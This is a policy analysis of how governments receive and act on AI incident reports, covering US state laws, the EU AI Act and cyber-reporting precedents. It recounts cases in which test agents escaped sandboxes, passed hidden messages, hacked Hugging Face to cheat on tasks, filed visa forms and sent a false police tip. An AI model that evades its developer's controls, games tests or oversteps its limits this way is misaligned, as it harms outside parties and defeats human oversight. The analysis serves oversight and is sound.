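# Designing government bodies that can act on AI safety incident reports

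## What happens to an AI incident report inside government

An AI incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system, which a developer, user, victim or employee sends to a government body. The European Union has required such reports from the developers of the most capable AI models since August 2025, and California since January 2026. US federal agencies invite them. The receiving agency may be an emergency office, a financial regulator or a cybersecurity agency, and most of these had other duties before they handled AI incident reports. A report has an effect only if someone in the agency reads it, understands it, compares it with other reports and acts on it.

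### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own using software tools. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these limits without human direction. They left one another notes on an internal server that OpenAI had provided only for installing software, and they got out to the internet. Then, stuck on test questions, they looked for answers on other companies' systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets.

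The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack that AI agents had run from end to end. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but did not know whose model was behind them. It considered a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, but the agents were using neither. On July 19 a security alert pointed OpenAI to odd activity in its own network, and the next day its staff connected that activity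 to Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public on July 21. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the breach a week after it happened.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to act in late May, when one of its teams saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet. In early July, after the agents had knocked out the internal server, the company opened a security incident, blocked the route it knew about, rebuilt the server and resumed testing. OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders of that response did not understand what the other team had seen. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. For over a month, the people who knew about the warning signs had not been the ones deciding whether to resume testing. A government agency can fail in the same way, and information usually has to pass through more people there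 before it reaches those who decide.

Several authorities heard about the breach. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a think tank on AI governance. California officials said that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The FBI declined to comment, Combs (2026) noted in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

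Outsiders can't easily see what any of them did next. Investigators may well have worked on the case in private, but most of what other developers could learn from it came from the two companies' own posts and from a review that OpenAI had asked outside researchers to do. GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI could have notified the EU without publishing anything, and other developers would have learned nothing. More broadly, GovAI says the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

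Other developers had good reason to want a warning, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that researchers at the leading companies thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes had happened over the summer. If that is roughly right, an agency that received a report of every escape would struggle just to read them all.

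### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026, three US agencies named this kind of event in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of voluntary recommendations for companies that train or test advanced AI. Federal documents of that period call advanced AI "super intelligence" or SI. The three agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

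The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that break the limits their operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take those actions, so the definition excludes cases where an agent follows hidden commands in a malicious web page. An event can count as a control incident even if it harms no outsiders. A near miss is an event that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

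Under these definitions, an agent has arguably caused a control incident once it gets onto the internet against its operator's restrictions, even if it does nothing there. On that reading, OpenAI had an incident to report in late May, more than six weeks before the agents ran any code at Hugging Face.

### The steps between a report and a result

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes three activities that people often conflate. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that qualifies. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage. A government can have a good reporting law and still be poor at information sharing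 and incident response.

Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie reporting to the public purposes it serves. For AI, that means asking what has to happen after a report arrives. The process has eight steps, including the one that produces the report.

1. Duty or invitation to report. A law obliges somebody to report, or an agency asks for reports. Without either, the government finds out when a company or its victim decides to publish.
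2. Receipt. The agency takes the report in through a secure channel, records it and knows whom to call with questions. Without this step, the report sits in an unwatched inbox, or its details leak.
3. Triage. Staff sort reports by urgency and seriousness. Without it, news of an agent that is still active waits behind a month of minor malfunctions.
4. Analysis. Technical staff work out what happened and compare the report with others. Without it, two accounts of the same event stay apart, as Hugging Face's and OpenAI's did until July 20.
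5. Investigation. Somebody collects evidence beyond the report itself, such as logs and interviews. Without it, the agency knows only what the reporter noticed and chose to tell.
6. Warning. The agency tells others who face the same danger. Without it, the next company repeats the mistake.
7. Intervention. The agency gets the developer to fix, restrict or stop something, by order or by persuasion. Without it, the developer can carry on with the arrangement that failed.
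8. Feedback. The agency tells the reporter what came of the report. Without it, reporters see no return on candor and send as little as they can.

Few reports need all eight, and the order can vary. For example, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens on July 16, when nobody outside OpenAI could have identified the intruder. OpenAI's full technical report followed on August 26. An agency that waited for that report before warning anyone would have acted almost six weeks after Hugging Face did.

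A report can also get lost between agencies. CISA tells organizations that reporting a cyber incident to it does not replace any duty they have to report to state agencies, the FBI or fusion centers, which are state and local hubs for sharing intelligence. This is sensible legal advice, but it means that several offices can each hold part of the information about one event, with none of them responsible for combining it.

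### Who receives AI incident reports

As of December 2026 the main recipients are these:

- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports under SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models).
- New York has given the task to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers; developers' duties under its law, the RAISE Act, are due to begin on January 1, 2027.
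- Illinois has also provided for a recipient at state level.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports of serious incidents from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and has had enforcement powers over them since August 2026.
- NIST takes voluntary reports through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which works on standards for advanced AI.
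- NSA, an intelligence agency, has a Super Intelligence Security Center that co-wrote the October guidance, and is another voluntary channel.
- CISA, the third voluntary channel, already takes reports of ordinary cyber incidents.

The federal part of this list is still changing. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for those disclosures (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The three agencies published their guidance the next day, and it is voluntary. A company reading both could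 reasonably be unsure whether it had to report an incident and which office to contact first.

### What cybersecurity programs can and cannot teach

None of these AI channels has much of a record yet, but cybersecurity and homeland security programs do. CISA and other parts of DHS have for years received reports that private firms would rather keep quiet, and the firms' reasons also apply to AI incidents. Hoefer observes that a candid AI report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. That information would be as useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as to safety engineers. Congress tried to ease the same worry about sharing cyber threat data with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 information-sharing act), which offered legal protection to companies that shared it.

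Auditors have also reviewed these programs repeatedly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress, and the DHS inspector general is an independent auditor inside the department. Their reports are about the best available test of whether a receiving agency works, because the auditors could examine its internal operations.

Cyber incident reporting shows how long the first of the eight steps can take, even in a field with an established agency and a settled vocabulary. In 2022 Congress passed a law, known as CIRCIA, to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents to CISA. More than four years later, in November 2026, the rule to carry it out was still awaiting White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

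Still, the comparison has limits, most obviously that an AI incident may have no attacker. While the rule is pending, CISA has revised its existing form, which now covers entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking techniques. The changes should help analysts prioritize reports and spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). This is useful when one group of hackers attacks one victim after another, because an agency that knows the group's methods can tell the next target what to block.

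In a control incident there is often no group to track. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. Neither the visa applications nor a false tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July involved hacking. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a slide deck from a technology investor that serves US intelligence agencies, lists unintentional AI failures such as user error, discrimination and unauthorized decisions alongside deliberate ones such as data poisoning. NIST has begun to adjust. The bulletin on its May workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update to NIST's standard guide to cyber incident response as future work. The two kinds of incident do overlap. For Hugging Face, the July breach was a cyber intrusion,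 and the usual cyber response suited it well.

An agency investigating an AI incident will also often depend for evidence on the company whose conduct is in question, because only a few companies develop the most capable models. Hugging Face had its log of what the agents did, but only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning and the records of their training. With ordinary intrusions, the victim usually holds much of the evidence, and an agency can check reports from thousands of victims against one another.

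That firm may not have looked either. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organization METR, told Congress that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to review. A reporting deadline doesn't help when the developer hasn't noticed the event. Anthropic, for example, did not detect the false police tip until late September, about two months after its model sent it.

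The hardest difference to deal with is that nobody understands the causes very well. Hugging Face could close the flaws the agents had used, rebuild its machines and replace its credentials. OpenAI had done much the same to its own server in early July, but the agents found another way out within days, because fixing the flaw didn't address why they were trying to get out. OpenAI later traced the behavior to four patterns, among them cheating on tests and a reluctance to give up on tasks that looked impossible, but it was tentative about how training had produced them. One of its better clues was that the 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An analyst looking for hacking techniques would have had no reason to check how hard the tasks were.

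## Which events must be reported, to whom and how fast

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI incident reporting. The state laws define a reportable event in almost the same words and differ mainly in how fast a developer must report and to which office. EU law bases its definition on a different list of harms.

California's SB 53 came first. In the text that Counsel Stack publishes, current as of May 2026, a frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident". An event can qualify in four ways:

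1. Someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), changes them or copies them out, and a death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

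A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

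These definitions can give odd results. If a developer lost control of a model and one person broke an arm, the developer would have to report it. If a model stole $900 million on its own and hurt nobody, the first three categories wouldn't apply, and the duty to report would depend on whether the model had deceived its developer.

The duty is also limited to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The amount of computing used is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a developer that trains efficiently could build a dangerous model below that threshold. California encourages but does not require reports about models below it.

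New York replaced its first, broader law with a final version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version moved closer to California's law on key definitions but kept a much shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as replaced, has the same four categories, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

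The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

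The Act doesn't give these developers a fixed number of days to report. The deadlines come from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI has signed. They depend on the type of harm, and the code has one category that the Act's definition lacks. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

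| Law | Reportable events | Recipient | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four categories of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to any suitable authority | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same four | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | Same as California | January 2027 |
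| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Same four | State emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | Same as California | 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office | 15 days for most serious harms, 10 for a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2025 |

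Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's core requirements as substantially the same as California's and New York's. That is fair, but two details matter to whoever receives the reports.

State laws differ on when the reporting deadline starts to run. In California it runs from the day the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is still working out whether an event meets the definition can argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) makes that argument harder, because the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened. Illinois uses the same test.

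In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent danger to life must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That makes sense for saving lives, but the authority need not be the office that handles AI incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services could therefore learn of the most dangerous kind of event two weeks after a police department did.

The contents of the reports will also differ. A state report can be short, giving only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The EU code requires far more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists among its requirements a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's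 part in it, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Developers send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### The Hugging Face breach under each law

Pho reported that California officials concluded that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold. The legal text helps explain why. Nobody is known to have died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out the first and third categories. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are in the definition of catastrophic risk, but nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near a billion dollars.

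Whether the fourth category applies is less clear. The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, and the exception for evaluations seems not to apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive their developer. But two other phrases leave room for doubt. An agent can get past a control without deceiving anyone, so the message board on the internal server may not count as a "deceptive technique". And no court has said what demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Agents that run code on 41 of another company's servers without human direction are surely some evidence about the risk of larger attacks, but a developer deciding whether to report has an obvious reason to read both phrases narrowly.

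New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same breach would probably go unreported there too, and their 72-hour deadlines would never start. This is hard to reconcile with the findings attached to the RAISE Act, in which New York's legislators wrote that reporting keeps authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Under three of the four categories, a developer has nothing to report until the harm has happened.

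OpenAI notified the EU AI Office, but lawyers disagree on how firm its duty to do so was. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

There are at least three reasons for doubt. First, the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, which are products built on models, but this reporting duty falls on the models' developers. *AI Act Incident Notification*, a legal commentary, treats this as a contradiction in the Act. Second, the harm fits the definition awkwardly, because stolen code and a hijacked server would have to amount to serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The voluntary code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event much better, but such a code probably cannot widen a definition in a statute. Third, the Act regulates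 models that companies place on the EU market, which may exclude a model still in internal testing.

If the five-day deadline applied and ran from July 20, when OpenAI's staff made the connection to Hugging Face, the company had until July 25 to report.

### Proposals to lower the threshold

The breach prompted efforts to change California's rules. OpenAI itself asked for amendments to SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order in September 2026. But a governor's order can't rewrite a statutory definition, so only the legislature could lower the threshold for mandatory reports.

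Legislators already have a wider definition in SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed before Wiener wrote SB 53. Pho reports that Wiener now considers it a mistake to have dropped the original bill. AGORA's copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, defines a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by certain means. These include a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested, the escape of its weights, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The Hugging Face breach clearly fits the first and last of these.

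New York's original RAISE Act had a similar test. In the version the state Senate passed before the 2026 amendment, an event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Both older definitions were based on evidence of future danger, while the current ones are mostly based on damage already done.

The older wording also has a weakness. Coding agents routinely do things their users didn't request, and most of these are trivial. Only the clause about increased risk excludes the trivial cases, and it leaves that judgment to the developer. Two companies could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same behavior.

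California already uses a slightly wider definition in its protections for AI companies' employees who raise concerns, as Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows. Under this definition, unauthorized access to model weights also counts if it leads only to property damage, and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a theft of weights that the company has no duty to report.

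*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) instead proposes that developers write a "national security case" before deploying a system, a set of claims about why its risk to national security is acceptably low. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If OpenAI had claimed that its sandboxes would contain its agents, that claim would have failed in late May, when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet.

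The threshold is attractive because it follows each system's safety argument and can require a report before anyone is hurt. But a developer that makes few safety claims would have to report little. A duty tied to deployment could also miss the testing stage, where the summer's escapes happened.

### Control incidents and near misses

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary but covers much more than the statutes. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) says the guidance is aimed at organizations whose agents work on long tasks with little human supervision, especially when the models have not yet been deployed or have reduced safeguards.

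A control incident requires no injury or property damage. The operator's limits that an agent breaks can be implicit, so a company can't escape the definition by not writing them down. The incident can occur during development, evaluation or use. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery without authorization, contact outsiders or make payments. Severity can vary widely, and the agencies list a scoring scale as future work.

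A near miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, but the incident doesn't happen. An agent that finds an unguarded route to the internet and doesn't use it would be a near miss. If the agent uses the route, that is a control incident. A monitor that fails for a day while agents are running would also be a near miss.

Federal law's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the guidance reproduces in a footnote, includes events that "imminently" jeopardize a system and imminent threats of violating security policies. Some events that count as near misses for AI would therefore be full incidents for an ordinary computer network.

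The argument for requiring companies to report near misses is strongest where serious harm is rare, because an agency that hears only about disasters has few cases to learn from and learns from them too late. Near misses are more common and often have the same causes. A legal duty to report also helps companies that are open about their failures. When reporting is voluntary, a company that tells the government its monitor failed looks worse than a competitor that had the same failure and kept quiet. Requiring both to report removes that disadvantage.

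One objection is that there would be too many reports. If there really were hundreds or thousands of escapes over the summer of 2026, there must have been many more near misses. Another is that "foreseeable risk" is a matter of opinion. If failing to report carries a penalty, lawyers will decide what counts, and they may either send everything or describe each event as blandly as they can. Perhaps the most serious problem is that a company has to report only what it notices, so each additional reportable category slightly discourages it from monitoring.

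Aviation in the United States has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain listed events even if nobody is hurt, including some cases in which a pilot has to obey a collision alarm to avoid another aircraft. People can report other events to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The mandatory list works because the events on it are specific, so a pilot doesn't have to judge whether a collision alarm showed increased risk.

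A similar approach would probably suit AI. A legislature could start by requiring reports of control incidents that harm nobody, which would provide much of what people hope to get from near-miss reports. Such a law would arguably have covered what OpenAI's team saw in late May, even without a rule on near misses. Legislators could then add a few specific near misses, such as an agent obtaining working credentials that nobody gave it, and leave other near misses to voluntary reporting.

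New York and Illinois could also use summaries they will already be receiving to track less urgent events. Large frontier developers there will have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Those summaries could include a count of near misses by type, so the agencies wouldn't need a separate report on each one.

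### Three clocks

The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police illustrates three separate periods that people tend to lump together as the "deadline".

The first period runs from the event to its detection. In Philadelphia it lasted from July to late September, and no reporting deadline applied during that time. Under each of the laws, the deadline runs only from when the developer discovers an incident, has grounds to believe one has occurred or becomes aware of one.

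The second period, from detection to the report, is the only one that the statutory deadlines limit. If the false tip had been reportable, New York's rule would have given Anthropic until about the end of September and California's until around mid-October. But an event like this, with no injury and no catastrophic damage, would almost certainly fall outside both laws. It fits the federal definition of a control incident well, provided nobody had instructed the model to send the tip.

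The third runs from the report to the moment when those affected find out. Here that means the police, who had a false tip in their files, and anyone it might have led them to suspect. The reporting sections of the three state laws don't require the developer or the agency to tell them. An emergency office could receive a prompt and accurate report while detectives still treated the tip as real. The federal guidance does better because it lists coordination with affected parties as a separate practice, alongside notifying the government.

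At Hugging Face, the first period was about a week for the intrusion itself. OpenAI issued a public disclosure a day after its staff made the connection.

In both cases most of the delay came before detection. Shortening the reporting deadline from California's 15 days to New York's 72 hours saves at most 12 days, while Anthropic took around 60 days to notice the tip. These are only two cases, and both companies reported fairly openly once they knew. The time between detection and reporting could matter a great deal with a more reluctant company. But legislators who want faster warnings have more to gain from earlier detection than from another cut in the deadline.

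Signatories to the EU code agree to look for signs of serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems to them. The European Commission also expects developers to keep records before anything goes wrong. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that early signs of an incident are scattered and that companies easily lose or overwrite them. The federal guidance recommends testing the monitors and setting up channels for reports from affected third parties.

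All three state laws also let members of the public report directly to the government, so the Philadelphia police could have filed a report if such a law had covered the event and they had recognized that the tip came from an AI. The agencies must review the reports developers send them, but the laws say only that they "may" review reports from the public.

### What CIRCIA shows about workload

The reporting threshold determines how many reports an agency gets. The best-documented attempt to estimate that number comes from CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Under the law, covered organizations must report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

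In April 2024, CISA published a proposed rule that it estimated would cover 316,244 organizations and produce 210,525 reports by 2033, at a total cost to industry and government of about $2.6 billion. That is more than 20,000 reports a year once the rule is running, or fewer than one a year for every ten organizations covered. The rule would cover so many organizations because it included most businesses above a certain size in any critical infrastructure sector, as well as smaller ones that met extra criteria.

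Industry groups objected that CISA's proposal covered too many companies and too many minor incidents. They also complained that it demanded a lot of detail from staff who would still be fighting an intrusion, and that much of it duplicated what companies already sent to other regulators. Several members of Congress agreed that CISA had gone beyond the intent of the law. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for a final rule and still hasn't issued one. Nobody has to report incidents under the law until that rule takes effect.

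In AI reporting, by contrast, the number of reports depends almost entirely on which events count, because only a handful of companies train models above the 10^26 threshold. Under the state definitions, an office might receive no mandatory reports in a whole year. Under the federal definition of a control incident, a thousand escapes over one summer would mean about 11 reports a day from perhaps five or six companies. Near misses would add to that total.

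Too few reports and too many are both bad for the agency. Staff who never see a report don't learn to judge one, and it is hard to justify hiring engineers to wait for the first. At 11 reports a day, staff need a way to sort them before they can investigate any. A legislature that lowers the threshold is therefore also making a staffing decision. CISA had to publish its estimate before its rule could take effect, which gave critics something concrete to dispute. It would be sensible for a state to do the same before it amends its definition.

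### Duplicate reports

Federal agencies already had many rules for reporting cyber incidents before anyone wrote one for AI. In a 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements in effect across 22 agencies, and seven more proposed. Their definitions, deadlines and forms varied, so the department recommended a shared definition, a common timeline and a model form.

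AI reporting is developing in the same way on a smaller scale. Suppose that in 2027 a frontier developer loses control of an agent, which breaks into a hospital's systems, and a patient is injured as a result. The developer would have to report to one office in New York, two in Illinois and one in California. If patients were still in danger, it would also have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, and it might have to notify the EU AI Office. Once CIRCIA's rule is in force, the hospital might have to report the same intrusion to CISA.

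Some of this duplication adds little work. The three states require nearly the same few facts, so a developer can write one statement within 72 hours and send it to all of them. The hospital's report would hardly duplicate the developer's, since it would describe the damage rather than the agent, and an investigator would need both. The duplication would burden governments more, because several offices would each have to work out what happened, most of them from a few sentences.

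Lawmakers have mostly dealt with overlapping reporting duties by letting one report satisfy several of them. CIRCIA allows this when another federal agency already collects substantially similar information on a similar schedule and has an agreement to share it with CISA. The European Commission has proposed something similar for the AI Act's reporting rules on high-risk AI systems. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, companies in sectors with equivalent duties, such as critical infrastructure, would report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act and everything else under their sector's rules.

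Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, according to the text of the law's reporting section at Counsel Stack. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and doing so counts as complying with the state's reporting duty. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it breaks state law.

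But California could accept a federal standard that doesn't require any reports to the state. It would then learn about incidents at companies based there only if the federal government chose to share the information. New York copied most of the clause but requires developers that use the federal route to send the state a copy of each report at the same time. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits of how large developers assess catastrophic risk and report incidents.

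California currently has no binding federal rule on AI incidents to designate. It can also designate guidance documents, so in theory it could designate the October practices, which would make them enforceable against any developer that opted in. But the Office of Emergency Services would first have to find that voluntary guidance is substantially equivalent to a legal duty, which seems hard to justify. The disclosure process the White House assigned to Emil Michael may be a better candidate. If it is, New York will still get its copies, but California may not.

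## Confidentiality and legal protection for those who report

In its account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI admits that the people who restarted testing in July did not understand the warning signs that another team had seen in May. Other AI developers can learn from this about passing on warnings, but a lawyer for any company the agents broke into could use it as evidence that OpenAI had notice of the danger and carried on.

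A more thorough report increases this risk. Hoefer notes that the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analyses and after-action reports. A root-cause analysis is more or less a company's written explanation of what it got wrong. *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* (Prickett, 2026) reports that insurers expect multi-million-dollar claims if people sue AI developers over what their systems do.

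If a company commissions a candid report on an incident, people suing the company may be able to obtain it. After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank hired a security firm to write a report on the causes, and argued that the customers suing it had no right to see it. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. The bank had given copies to four regulators, among others, and the judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that, to avoid such disclosure, lawyers sometimes tell investigators to leave out recommendations or to write no report at all.

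Legislators have five main ways to make candor less costly:

- Exemption from public-records law. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents, anyone can ask an agency for its documents. Agencies can usually withhold confidential business information, but the person asking can challenge that in court. A specific exemption mostly settles the matter in advance.
- Limits on regulatory use. The government promises not to use the report to penalize the company that sent it. Regulators can normally still act on the same facts if they learn them some other way.
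- Preserved privilege. A company can usually keep its confidential communications with its lawyers out of an opponent's hands, but may lose that right by showing them to outsiders, including the government. A preservation clause means that sharing them with the agency doesn't count.
- Immunity from suit. Nobody can sue the company for having shared the information. This is narrower than it sounds, because people can still sue over the incident itself.
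- Removal of identifying details. Either the reporter or the agency takes out names. In a confidential system the agency knows who reported and keeps it secret, while in an anonymous one even the agency doesn't know.

How much protection to give depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. They found that few systems try both to learn from failures and to punish those responsible, since the two goals often call for opposite designs. A voluntary system run by a regulator won't get many reports if those reporting expect fines. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both learning and punishment may need separate systems.

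### The 2015 information-sharing act

The 2015 information-sharing act offers the broadest protections of any US program for sharing information about cyber threats. It covers companies that voluntarily share signs of an attack, or ways to defend against one, with the federal government or each other. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists exemption from federal and state disclosure laws, as well as protection from liability and from antitrust law, which might otherwise deter competitors from sharing information. In return, companies must remove personal information from what they share. The act also has safeguards on privilege and regulatory use, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

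Congress gave the act a ten-year term, and it expired on September 30, 2025. Companies could still share information after that, but Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* warned that the protections no longer applied to new exchanges. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* reported that Congress revived the act on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days.

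The next extension, which President Trump signed on February 3, applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. ("CISA 2015" is lawyers' nickname for the act, not the agency.) So companies that had shared information during the gap were protected. But a company lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether to approve a disclosure couldn't have known this would happen.

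*Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap funding bill in September 2026 moved the act's expiry date to December 11. The act was therefore still in force in early December, but only days from expiring. According to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026), the House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years and the Senate version would not.

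The dispute has little to do with the act itself. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include a ban on government pressure on social media companies over users' speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that the committee's senior Democrat has accused him of confusing the act with the agency that shares its initials. Many companies depend on the act's protection, but its renewal has become a bargaining chip. The same could happen to an AI safe harbor with an expiry date.

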